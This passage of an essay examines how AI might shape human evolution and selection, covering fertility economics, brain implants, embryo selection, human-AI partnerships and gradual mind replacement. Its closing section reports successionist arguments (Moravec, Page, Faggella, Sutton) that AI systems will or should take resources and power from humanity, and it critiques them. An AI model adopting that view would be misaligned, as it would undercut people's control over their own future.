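Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain their results with an economic theory of family size. A higher wage makes children easier to afford, but it also increases the earnings a parent loses by taking time to care for them. A parent who gives up a tenth of a working year loses $3,000 on a salary of $30,000 and $10,000 on a salary of $100,000. In their model, lost earnings matter more to people on low incomes and to single parents, while the two effects roughly balance at higher incomes. This fits the finding that selection against traits that raise earnings is strongest among the poor.

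If machines took over nearly all paid work, neither parent in that example would lose any wages by looking after a child. By the same theory, selection against the traits that once helped people earn money should then weaken. Property would still make children easier to afford, so owners might have more of them than people who owned nothing. If everyone lived on an equal payment for each member of the household, that advantage would shrink, and family size would depend mostly on how much people wanted children.

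Such a reversal has happened before. The 2025 review describes about 15,000 English wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the wealthiest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. The link between income and family size turned negative as countries industrialized. It now seems to be turning positive again in some rich countries, probably because careers and families have become easier to combine.

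Over a much longer period, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* found that genetic variants that now predict more schooling became more common, the opposite of the recent trend in Iceland. There were no schools for most of that time, and many of the same variants go with a lower risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have had nothing to do with learning. But the reversal suggests that Iceland's twentieth-century trend would be a poor basis for predicting selection in an economy run by machines.

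### Could AI domesticate people?

The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks considered AI's influence more directly in "How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?", a 2024 review in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*. He set aside annihilation and enslavement and asked how everyday use of AI might affect human evolution over many generations, according to Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways*. He compared AI to other species that have shaped human evolution, including partners, parasites and competitors.

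His model for this is the domestication of dogs, which he describes in Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. Wolves began to hang around human camps some 30,000 years ago. People chased away or killed the most excitable ones, and the survivors became tamer, although nobody had planned to breed a pet. Boudry and Friederich thought of people as the breeders of AI, but Brooks's comparison suggests that AI systems could also change which people have children, without anyone intending it.

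As a partner, AI could remember things for people. Brooks thinks writing and shared knowledge have already reduced how much each person needs to remember, and that this helps explain why human brains have shrunk over recent millennia. He predicts AI could speed up this shrinkage. Smaller heads would make birth safer, and people could still do remarkable things as long as they had access to the machines.

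This is probably his weakest prediction. The palaeoanthropologist Christopher Stringer, in *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*, attributes some of the shrinkage to smaller bodies, which need smaller brains to run them. Even if people no longer need full-sized brains, brains shrink only if people with smaller ones leave more surviving children. Safer births used to give them one advantage, but surgeons have removed much of the danger of difficult births in rich countries, where people use AI most.

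A technology that helps people can also become a parasite. Brooks's example is social media, which began as a useful way to keep in touch and now takes time that many users need for sleep and company. If people who can't put their phones down have fewer children, resistance to distraction and provocation could spread. He also expects selection on personality and on susceptibility to mood disorders. These predictions depend on how such traits affect births, and the direction of the effect isn't obvious. Easily distracted people might have fewer children because they don't find a partner, or more because they neglect contraception.

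AI can also compete for people's affection. Chatbots now act as friends and lovers, and dating apps influence who meets whom. Brooks thought artificial friends and intimates were "likely already affecting mating success". Their users' descendants might become warier of strangers on a screen, or feel less lonely without human company and become more solitary.

Even a very large effect on births would hardly change human nature within a lifetime. Suppose a taste for artificial companions has a heritability of 0.3, and the fifth of the population with the strongest taste has half as many children as everyone else. Births would fall by 10 percent at once, but the average taste would fall by only about 0.05 standard deviations per generation. A change of one standard deviation would take about 600 years.

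Nobody can yet measure the effect on family size, because people who grew up with these companions are too young to have finished having children. A fall in dating or marriage among users would not prove that companions lead people to have fewer children, since lonely people may be more likely to use them, and some people who marry late still have as many children as others.

Brooks calls predicting the future a "mug's game" and thinks predicting evolution is even riskier. Biologists struggle to forecast the direction and speed of evolution even under controlled conditions. He expects AI's genetic effects to be small compared with its immediate effects on people's lives and culture.

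### Communities with large families

Culture can change a population much faster than genes can. Children may adopt their parents' whole way of life, including the belief that large families are good. Bostrom suggested that a culture that favours large families and opposes birth control might become dominant before any genetic change did. His main example was the Hutterites, a Christian group who live in communal farming colonies in North America, oppose birth control and regard a large family as a blessing. Hutterite women in the study he cited had nine children on average.

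He also cited smaller differences. Catholic women had about 20 percent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and women with a university education had 35 percent lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who have sworn not to have children, have a fitness of zero. The religion and education figures come from old studies of particular populations, so they don't show how either affects fitness in general.

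People who expect such communities to inherit the future also point to the Amish, Christians who restrict their use of cars, mains electricity and computers, and to the Haredim, strictly Orthodox Jews. Their argument is mostly arithmetic. In the table, a hypothetical community of 400,000 lives among eight billion other people, who average 1.5 children per couple. Every child survives and finds a partner, anyone who leaves adopts the outsiders' family size, and a generation lasts 28 years.

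| Children per couple in the community | Share of children who stay | When the community outnumbers everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 8th generation (about 220 years) |
| 6 | 85% | 9th generation (about 250 years) |
| 4 | 85% | 13th generation (about 360 years) |
| 6 | 30% | Never |
| 6 at first, falling by half a child each generation to 1.5 | 85% | Never (its share peaks at about 4%) |

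The top rows show how a tiny minority could replace the majority within a few centuries without persuading anyone to join. By comparison, the talent for learning new trades had changed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation by the ninth generation.

If the argument is right, the people who leave the most descendants in a world of machines may be among those who use them least. Someone who works with AI all day and spends the evening with an artificial companion might prosper and leave no descendants, while an Amish farmer who has never used a chatbot leaves 50 great-grandchildren. Hutterites farm with modern equipment, but like the Amish they marry young, bring up children within the faith and limit outside influences. Those habits may matter more than avoiding machines in general. A community could therefore use AI to run its farms and still forbid AI companions, if it managed to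 keep the two apart.

### Would the large families last?

Family size responds to selection more strongly than other traits because it correlates perfectly with number of children. In a country where couples averaged 1.5 children and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) was also 1.5, the average child would come from a family of 2.5, because large families supply more of the children. S would therefore be one child. With a heritability of 0.15, which Henneberg and Rühli take from a study of birth intervals, average family size would at first rise by 0.15 children per generation. If that rate continued and nothing else changed, it would reach two in a little over 90 years.

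Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, challenged the United Nations' population forecasts, which assumed that family size in rich countries would settle near a long-term average. In their model, family size tends to rise instead, because children from large families make up a growing share of each generation and partly share their parents' inclination to have many children. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will evolution undo the demographic transition* notes that the model relies on strong assumptions and shows only that a rebound in family size is plausible.

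Arenberg and colleagues (2022) answered in *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* that birth rates are falling in high-fertility groups too, and that some have already dropped below replacement level. With such a decline, the community in the bottom row of the table never makes up even a twentieth of the population, although it starts with six children per couple.

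They also objected that children resemble their parents only imperfectly. Suppose that some couples have three children and others have one. If 60 percent of the children from large families have large families themselves, each large family produces only 1.8 such children, fewer than the two needed to replace the parents. Even if a tenth of the children from small families switch to large ones, the whole population eventually shrinks by about 4 percent per generation. If the 60 percent is raised to 80 percent, the population instead grows by about 22 percent per generation. Whether it grows or shrinks therefore depends on how faithfully children copy their parents, which can change.

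Outside close-knit communities, the resemblance between parents' and children's family sizes is usually weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes early studies of the British upper classes that found correlations of only 0.04 to 0.21 between mothers and daughters. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that the link has weakened in France, where it was only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for the generation of the late 1920s. But most comparable studies of other rich countries found that it held steady or grew stronger.

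New ways of living can also keep drawing people away from large families. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* reviews a model by Kolk and colleagues in which a preference for many children inevitably takes over if children copy their parents closely. In the model, low fertility lasts only if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing. AI could supply such lifestyles by offering more absorbing entertainment, easier companionship or more things to do. Each new lifestyle would reduce births among the people it attracted, so families that resisted it would raise a larger share of the next generation. Those families would eventually take over only if resistance spread faster than new lifestyles appeared.

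Henneberg and Rühli expect growing infertility rather than a rebound. They argue that birth control has made family size mostly a matter of choice, so selection no longer removes mutations that make it hard to conceive, and that fertility treatment helps people pass these mutations on. In their model, every couple is infertile for biological reasons by about 2300. That date depends on assumed values for the number of genes, the mutation rate and how fast selection weakens. The model also assumes that selection keeps weakening as infertility spreads, although people who could conceive without help should then have a growing advantage. A more modest worry is reasonable. If many people came to depend on clinics to have children, they would be vulnerable to a breakdown that communities without such clinics might survive.

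Those communities are not self-sufficient, however. Amish farmers and carpenters sell to outsiders, and many Haredi families in Israel rely partly on public money because the men study religious texts instead of taking jobs. A small minority can live this way inside a rich economy, but it gets harder as the minority grows and the customers and taxpayers it relies on dwindle. Machines might undercut the carpenters, but they might also take the taxpayers' place if governments taxed machine output and paid the same amount for every child.

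A farming community that triples every generation also needs roughly three times as much land each time if it keeps farming the same way. In the earlier illustration of a thousandfold increase in machine labour, rents rose to 63 times their old level. Even a family that owned its farm would have to divide it among six children or buy more land at prices that machine labour had driven up.

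## Would augmentation keep people competitive?

Many technologists expect people to merge with machines, unlike the families who multiply by keeping machines at a distance. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people will do this by connecting their brains to virtual neurons in the cloud, which would give them millions of times the computing power they were born with. Elon Musk told the World Government Summit in Dubai in 2017 that people would probably need such a merger to stay useful. He thought the main obstacle was bandwidth, because someone typing with two thumbs sends about 10 bits a second, while a computer can send a trillion.

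In *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in 2018 after his death, the physicist Stephen Hawking expected some people to improve their genes even if the law forbade it. He thought people who had not done so would be unable to compete with them, and would presumably die out or become unimportant.

Hawking predicted that augmented people would outcompete other people, while Musk and Kurzweil hoped that augmented people could keep up with machines. An augmentation could easily give someone an advantage over other people without letting them keep up with machines. Whether children can inherit an augmentation also matters, since they can inherit edited genes but not brain implants.

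### What brain implants can do

Silicon Valley calls the union of human and artificial intelligence "the Merge", Vance explains in *The Merge*, a profile of Noland Arbaugh. Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant from Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. Software uses the signals from his neurons to move a cursor.

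Few people have such implants, and those who do have them for medical reasons. Neuralink counted more than 30 participants in November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a larger trial for people with the paralysing disease ALS, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The implant remains experimental. Blackrock Neurotech, an older company, still had many more users than Neuralink in mid-2025, according to Neurotech Reports (2025).

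The best published results with brain-computer interfaces are remarkable for people who could otherwise hardly communicate. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a trial volunteer who typed 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements, with 1.6 percent of the words wrong. Some Neuralink participants have reached 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Another Neuralink participant, whose implant decodes attempted speech, managed 75 words a minute in the first week with an error rate of 5.8 percent, according to iXBT's *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026).

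The table compares these speeds with those of people who don't need an implant. The last column is based on five letters per word and one bit per letter, and doesn't account for errors.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted finger movements (Brown University) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Implant, imagined finger movements (Neuralink) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Implant, attempted speech (Neuralink) | 75 | 6.3 |
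| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Clear spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |

Implants do better at moving a cursor. Neuralink's record is 11.32 bits a second, and the company puts able-bodied people with a mouse at 8 to 10. But Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that laboratories set different tasks and count bits differently, so these figures don't compare well with anyone else's. The more useful advance may be the time saved on recalibration. Neurons' signals drift, and participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating their software. After Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, some participants needed only 10 minutes.

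So a healthy office worker would gain little from today's implants, and would have to accept brain surgery to get it.

### Is the connection too slow, or the brain?

Musk assumes that people think faster than their thumbs can type. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, found evidence that thinking itself is slow. They measured human performance in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so a typist who strikes 10 keys a second sends about 10 bits a second.

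They then looked for tasks in which finger speed couldn't be the limit. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, covers their eyes and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder took in the one they were given in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. A champion who memorized the order of a pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorized strings of ones and zeros about 5. The senses, by comparison, take in around a billion bits a second, and nobody knows why so few of them affect what people do.

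Musk's comparison is unfair to people because it measures the two sides differently. His trillion bits a second include everything that passes down a wire, whereas the typist's 10 bits a second include only the choices that change the text. Measured the typist's way, an AI model that wrote 100 words a second would produce about 500 bits a second. That is 50 times the typist's rate rather than 100 billion times, but a company can run thousands of copies of the model.

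Better hardware can't close that gap if the person is the slow part. The implant maker Paradromics reports that its device carried more than 200 bits a second in a preclinical test (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026, *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*). This is the connection's capacity, not how fast anyone has communicated. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics accepts that human perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits a second.

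Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* why adding electrodes to a brain implant should bring diminishing returns. At first they help a great deal by bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors. But they also pick up words a person is reading silently, considering or holding back. Someone still has to decide which of those words to send, and that takes as long as before. Jiang also doubts that an implant could install a skill like playing the piano, since the skill depends on a particular pair of hands as well as on the brain. He leaves open the possibility that facts and abstract ideas would be easier to install.

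All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out faster thought that those bodies have no way to express. Such thought, if it exists, would have to be very fast to matter, because even at Angle's 50 bits a second, a person would choose at a tenth of the speed of that one AI model.

Low bandwidth would matter less if people only gave orders, since an order like "Sell the factory" takes very few bits. Neuralink has also tried this. According to iXBT, a man with ALS who can't move or speak thinks "Hey, Neuralink" and then a task, and the AI agent Grok takes over his computer and carries it out. The implant restores his ability to give orders, which most people can do by voice. Grok does the work in either case, and someone who can talk gains almost nothing from the implant.

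### How much could parents gain by choosing embryos?

Genetic enhancement would change the brain itself rather than its connections. The most practical method is embryo selection, in which a couple using IVF has several embryos tested and the clinic transfers the one with the highest polygenic score for a chosen trait. A few American companies already sell scores for intelligence.

The gain depends on how much the embryos differ and how well the score detects the differences. In their 2014 paper *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated the best case, assuming that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of two embryos would be about 4 points above the couple's average, the best of ten 11.5, and the best of a hundred 19. Real scores are much less accurate. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated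 in 2019 that choosing the top-scoring embryo would gain about 2.5 points on average, which would move a typical child from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Scores have improved since, but the gain from choosing among ten embryos would still be below 11.5 points.

A baby conceived at the end of 2026 will not turn 20 until 2047. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, 20 to 80 generations of AI will pass in the child's first 20 years. An advantage of a few IQ points might help the child compete with classmates, but it looks irrelevant against machines that improve noticeably every year.

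Shulman and Bostrom described a much faster method, which nobody has carried out in people. In a laboratory, scientists would grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's cells, combine them into new embryos, select the best and repeat. Ten rounds might add as much as 130 IQ points. No one knows whether a brain so far outside the human range would develop normally, and the resulting person would still take years to grow up.

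Higher ability might not bring more descendants, either. If the pattern in Iceland and Britain continued, parents who selected for schooling would also be selecting for slightly smaller families.

### Does a person add anything to an AI?

People can also augment themselves by working closely with AI, without surgery or IVF. Chess used to be the standard example. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult computers. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had machines, because they were better at deciding which program to trust. Many writers concluded that such teams were the future.

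In chess, the advantage didn't last, because programs became so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. Correspondence chess players are still allowed to consult programs for days over a single move, and nearly all games between the leading players now end in draws.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse. At identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, AI 73 percent and the two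 together 69 percent. People and AI together did relatively well at creating things such as text and images, though few experiments tested this.

In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Daniel McDuff and colleagues gave doctors difficult published cases and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. Doctors who could search the internet included the right one 44 percent of the time. Doctors with an AI model did so 52 percent of the time, and the model alone did so 59 percent of the time. These were written cases with known answers, whereas doctors also examine patients and talk to them. But AI has improved a great deal since the study, so on more tasks AI alone should now do better than a person working with it, as it did with the hotel reviews but not the birds.

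A little arithmetic shows why a helpful partner can become harmful without getting any worse. Suppose an AI is right with probability *p*. A reviewer corrects a fraction *u* of its mistakes and wrongly changes a fraction *v* of its right answers. The two together beat the AI alone only if

u × (1 − p) > v × p.

The table assumes a reviewer who catches half the mistakes and spoils 4 percent of the right answers.

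| AI alone | Mistakes the reviewer corrects | Right answers the reviewer spoils | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.0% | 3.2% | 86.8% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 95.5% |

A reviewer who learned never to make a right answer wrong would always help, but would correct only one in 200 answers from the AI that is right 99 percent of the time. That might be worth paying for in a hospital, but probably not in an advertising agency.

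Outside such tests, people still supply much that AI lacks, including knowledge of what a client really wants and the legal authority to sign. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment has held up in occupations where people use AI as an aid. Working with AI therefore seems to be an advantage in 2026, but chess suggests that AI may eventually not need a human partner.

### Replacing a mind piece by piece

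If adding tools to a human mind isn't enough to keep people competitive, the remaining option is to change the mind itself. Moravec described how this might happen in two stages, each made of small, sensible steps.

The first stage begins with old age. People get used to operating robot bodies remotely, and as their own senses fade, they connect their nerves directly to the equipment. Eventually they discard most of the body and live as brains on life support. When the brain also begins to fail, surgeons replace it bit by bit with electronic parts that do the same job. In the end nothing of the original remains, but Moravec believed the person's thoughts and awareness would continue and be clearer than ever.

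This person can now run on faster hardware but still thinks like a human being, so the second stage begins. To save computing, the person replaces the simulated body with a simpler program that feels about the same. The person still perceives the world as colours, smells and faces, which is an inefficient way to handle data, so they buy better mental processes from the AI systems, one at a time, and end up much like them. Moravec thought the result might be wonderful but could not be called human.

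Hence the dilemma. Modest changes leave people behind the machines, and changes large enough to keep up may leave little of the people.

The usual reply is that gradual change preserves identity. A woman of 70 shares few opinions or memories with the girl she was at seven, yet she is the same person because each year led into the next. The philosopher David Chalmers made a related argument about consciousness in the 1990s. If chips that worked exactly like neurons replaced someone's neurons one by one, the person would keep behaving and talking normally. It seems absurd that their experience could fade without their noticing, so it probably wouldn't fade.

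Chalmers's argument supports Moravec's first stage, in which each new part does what the old one did, but not the second, in which the new parts are meant to work differently. The woman of 70 is a better comparison for the second stage, but making changes gradually doesn't limit how much a person can change in total. If each upgrade preserves 95 percent of what was distinctive about someone, 60 upgrades preserve less than 5 percent.

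Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that survival can be a matter of degree and that strict identity isn't what people should care about. Someone who agrees might be content to become a very different mind, as long as it grew out of their own memories and aims. That would be easier to accept if they chose the changes themselves. In Moravec's scenario, competition determines most of the changes, because people give up whatever puts them at too great a disadvantage.

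The dilemma is weaker for people who don't have to match the machines. Someone with secure property could stop after the first stage, or never start, and accept a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

### Could people and AI become one individual?

People might also survive by becoming part of something that competes as a whole. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that people and AI could go through a major transition of the kind Szathmáry described, after which selection would act on pairs of one person and one AI.

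An experiment in his paper shows how selection on pairs can work. Researchers filled 60 small wells with a mixture of red and green bacteria. Every two days they discarded 30 of the communities and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green bacteria, which grow faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mixture, both colours persisted, because selection on the pair protected the slower-growing red bacteria.

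In a partnership with AI, people would be the slower partner. The red bacteria were slower too, but they survived because someone kept discarding the wells in which they were losing. Rainey calls such an outside arrangement a scaffold, and expects the partners to evolve to depend on each other, eventually making the scaffold unnecessary.

Human–AI pairs would have to meet Lewontin's conditions, of which heritability is probably the hardest. Genes pass on the human half. Rainey suggests that the AI half could be passed on by copying parents' AI systems, shaped by years of living with them, onto their children's devices. A law could require this. Something similar already happens when a child gets a parent's old phone with the apps still on it. Rainey considers the objection that a hammer can also pass from parent to child and affect how well they live, and answers that a hammer can't learn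 from its owner and change what the owner does.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, separates three routes:

- AI remains a persistent system that doesn't reproduce, but it changes which people have children.
- AI systems form lineages of their own and become partners of people, as separate microbes once did.
- Children inherit AI from their parents as part of growing up.

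Current language models fit the first route, which doesn't by itself create a new individual. For the second route, Schönfeldt notes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that it remains unclear how people and self-copying AI lineages would come under joint selection.

The third route is the clearest in theory, but today's AI industry works against it. If one company updates everybody's assistant overnight, a child's AI resembles the neighbours' as much as the parents', and each pair of person and AI has little of its own to pass on. A parent's AI would also be obsolete by the time the child grew up. Families could hand down the stored memories and habits and run them on newer models, which might be enough. Even then, selection on the pairs could go no faster than human generations.

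Rainey thinks companies might reach that point sooner. If a firm stored its routines, training and know-how in an AI system, it could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff around it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition would favour firms that produced many successful offspring. People would keep their jobs in such firms insofar as they followed the AI's routines.

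In either case people would have a role, though perhaps not the leading one. Rainey wrote about the idea in 2025 with the biologist Michael Hochberg. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarizes their view that people could supply reproduction and energy while AI handled the information. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but subordinate to its nucleus. Having built AI wouldn't entitle people to the controlling role. Hochberg is less worried. He says that in many of life's great transitions the parts lost their autonomy, yet the result was a more stable form of life. That is true of cells, but people, unlike mitochondria, have plans for their own lives that they could lose.

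The pair would not necessarily share a mind either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a group can evolve as a unit without thinking as one. He ranks human–AI ties in five levels, from using a tool to having a joint memory that both sides can consult, revise and apply to many parts of life. Support for a person's own thinking is already common, and stable two-way routines are emerging, but nobody has demonstrated the fifth level. Becoming half of an evolutionary individual would therefore not be enough to merge with AI in Kurzweil's sense.

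### People who can't afford augmentation, or refuse it

Hawking's unimproved people would include some who couldn't afford augmentation and others who didn't want it. While employers still need people, both groups could lose ground. If an implant let its owner do 20 percent more work in an hour, an employer who paid by results would pay everyone else about 83 percent as much per hour. The pay cut would hurt, but most people could live on what remained. If an AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, even people with the implant couldn't compete. Augmentation, like quick learning, may be most valuable while machines are good but not yet better and cheaper than augmented people.

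During that period the advantage could go mainly to people who are already rich. Public insurance might narrow the gap, and China has added a brain implant to its health insurance system, according to Chip.pl. But health insurance exists to treat illness, so an insurer that pays to restore a patient's speech has no obvious reason to pay to make a healthy programmer faster.

Genetic advantages could build up in families, depending on whom the children marry. Suppose a group of families gains 2.5 IQ points each generation by selecting embryos. If they marry only each other, they are 12.5 points ahead after five generations, or about 140 years. If they always marry outsiders, each child inherits only half of the lead built up so far, and the lead never exceeds 5 points. A separate caste would therefore form only if the families married strictly among themselves for a long time, and machines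 would probably overtake both groups well before then.

Buying an augmentation also makes the buyer dependent on whoever sells it. More than 350 people received artificial retinas from the American company Second Sight, which ran short of money in 2020 and stopped supporting the devices. Some were left with failing implants that nobody would repair. A worker whose job required an implant would be in a weak position if its maker went bankrupt, raised the subscription price or changed what the software did. Rainey similarly worries that, with inherited AI, a state or a religious group could alter what passes from parent to child and so steer whole families towards its own aims.

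Refusing an AI partner may be difficult even if the law protects the choice. Hardly anyone is legally required to own a smartphone, but banks, employers and schools increasingly assume that everyone has one. Someone who turned down an AI partner could similarly struggle to get a job or see a doctor. People who live on their own property, or in a community that supports its members, would have more freedom to refuse.

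Refusing augmentation would not necessarily be an evolutionary disadvantage. If implants and AI partners raised people's earnings but didn't lead them to have more children, those who refused could lose most of the good jobs and still, like the Amish, multiply faster than everyone else.

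## Should people accept the outcome of selection, and could they change it?

A correct forecast of who or what will multiply doesn't settle whether people should welcome the result. Most of the writers discussed so far would regard the displacement of people as a loss, but successionists think people should be willing to hand the world over to machines if machines can have better minds. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal* that the few people who hold this belief have great influence, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

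### Mind children and worthy successors

Moravec called the robots he expected "mind children". In *Robot*, he urged people to give them every advantage and to bow out once people had nothing more to contribute, as parents do. Futurism reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page argued at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party that digital life was the "natural and desirable" next step in cosmic evolution.

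The AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, on Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, the cosmologist Martin Rees describes humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that build their own successors. The former member of Congress Brad Carson disagreed at an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors, arguing that AI should remain a tool that helps people flourish, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

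Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains machines by trial and reward, has given one of the clearest arguments that succession will happen. He set it out in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
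3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed people as they are now, though the result could be good or bad. He encouraged people to feel positive about this succession. He thought they could choose whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. He also warned them against feeling permanently entitled to have things their way because they arrived first.

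Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that Sutton had gone further in 2023, when he told a Toronto conference that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He thought some of them, though not self-driving cars, might be more like citizens than tools.

The fourth step of his argument is the weakest, because the most powerful people today are not the most intelligent, and machines could gain a great deal of power without taking everything. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who spoke at the same conference, was too comforting when he said there were virtually no historical cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, since early humans wiped out species of large animals.

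Sutton also told Patel that the universe was moving from an age of replicators to an age of design. He said people can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but will understand the minds they design. Developers do not understand today's AI models very well, though, so by his distinction those models still resemble children.

Patel accepted all four steps but, unlike Sutton, was not reassured by them. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would be alarmed at handing them power. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat children. They don't plan a daughter's whole career, but they try to make her honest and unwilling to do harm. Sutton partly agreed, and added that change should be voluntary. It is hard to see how change could be voluntary if people who decline it will lose their resources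 and power anyway.

### Fitter does not mean worthier

Few successionists argue that machines will deserve to dominate the world simply because they will succeed in doing so. But Page's phrase "natural and desirable" conflates what will happen with what should happen, as does any argument that moves from "this is inevitable" to "people should be glad of it".

Bostrom suspected that some people are willing to let evolution take its course out of respect for the natural order or for might. He answered by imagining a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would think the outcome was good.

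The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, made the same point in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He wrote that if the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. He also argued that nature had produced thieves and murderers as much as philanthropists, so a tendency could not be shown to be good by the fact that it had evolved. Huxley thought ethical progress depended on combating the process that had made people rather than imitating it.

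Huxley compared civilisation to a garden. A gardener holds back the struggle for existence and changes the conditions to suit the plants he wants, and the plot returns to weeds once he stops. But Huxley opposed weeding out people. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character could pick out which of a hundred children would become stupid, idle or vicious. He also feared that the attempt would destroy the sympathy that holds a society together.

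Others were less cautious. Spencer had insisted that "fittest" did not mean "best", but he opposed state aid to the poor partly because he thought it helped the improvident to multiply. Historians call such reasoning social Darwinism. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving human stock by breeding. More than 30 American states later passed laws allowing compulsory sterilisation. In 1927 the Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck as "feeble-minded", although her school reports had been good. American doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, and German doctors about 400,000 under a Nazi law of 1933. The Nazi government then murdered many disabled people.

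Eugenicists misused the biology as well. They complained that the "unfit" were having too many children, which in Darwin's sense would have made them fitter. "Unfit" had come to mean people whom officials looked down on. Forecasts about which people are "fit" for a world of machines could be distorted in the same way, especially if governments used them to decide whom to educate, support or allow to have children.

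### Would morally better minds deserve the world?

Some people think future minds should inherit the world because they will be morally better, and the plague example doesn't rebut that view. People value consciousness, love, curiosity and understanding, and it would be odd to value them only in beings made of carbon. Hardly anyone mourns the apes whose descendants became human. If machines could love more deeply, understand more and suffer less, preferring people could look like tribalism.

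The research organisation Forethought has published an essay that considers handing decisions to AI systems that pursue what is good. One worry is that the result would be alien to human values. The essay replies that a future run by people is also likely to fall far short of its potential, so the handover would only have to do better than that. It adds that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway, and that on many philosophical views, what is good is what people would want if they could reflect on it perfectly.

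The second of these replies is weaker than it seems, because parents who expect their children to change their minds about many things can still object to a stranger choosing the new opinions. All three replies also depend on AI systems that pursue the good. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter points out that systems controlled by huge companies or states would presumably not be virtuous.

No one knows how to check this, either. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* lists some conditions that would make AI systems more acceptable heirs. One is that they are conscious. Consciousness in people seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AI systems have nothing like those. Another is that they are many distinct individuals instead of one hive mind. A third is that they care about things like art. Any ambitious mind would study physics, but one that wanted only to make paperclips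 might have no use for music.

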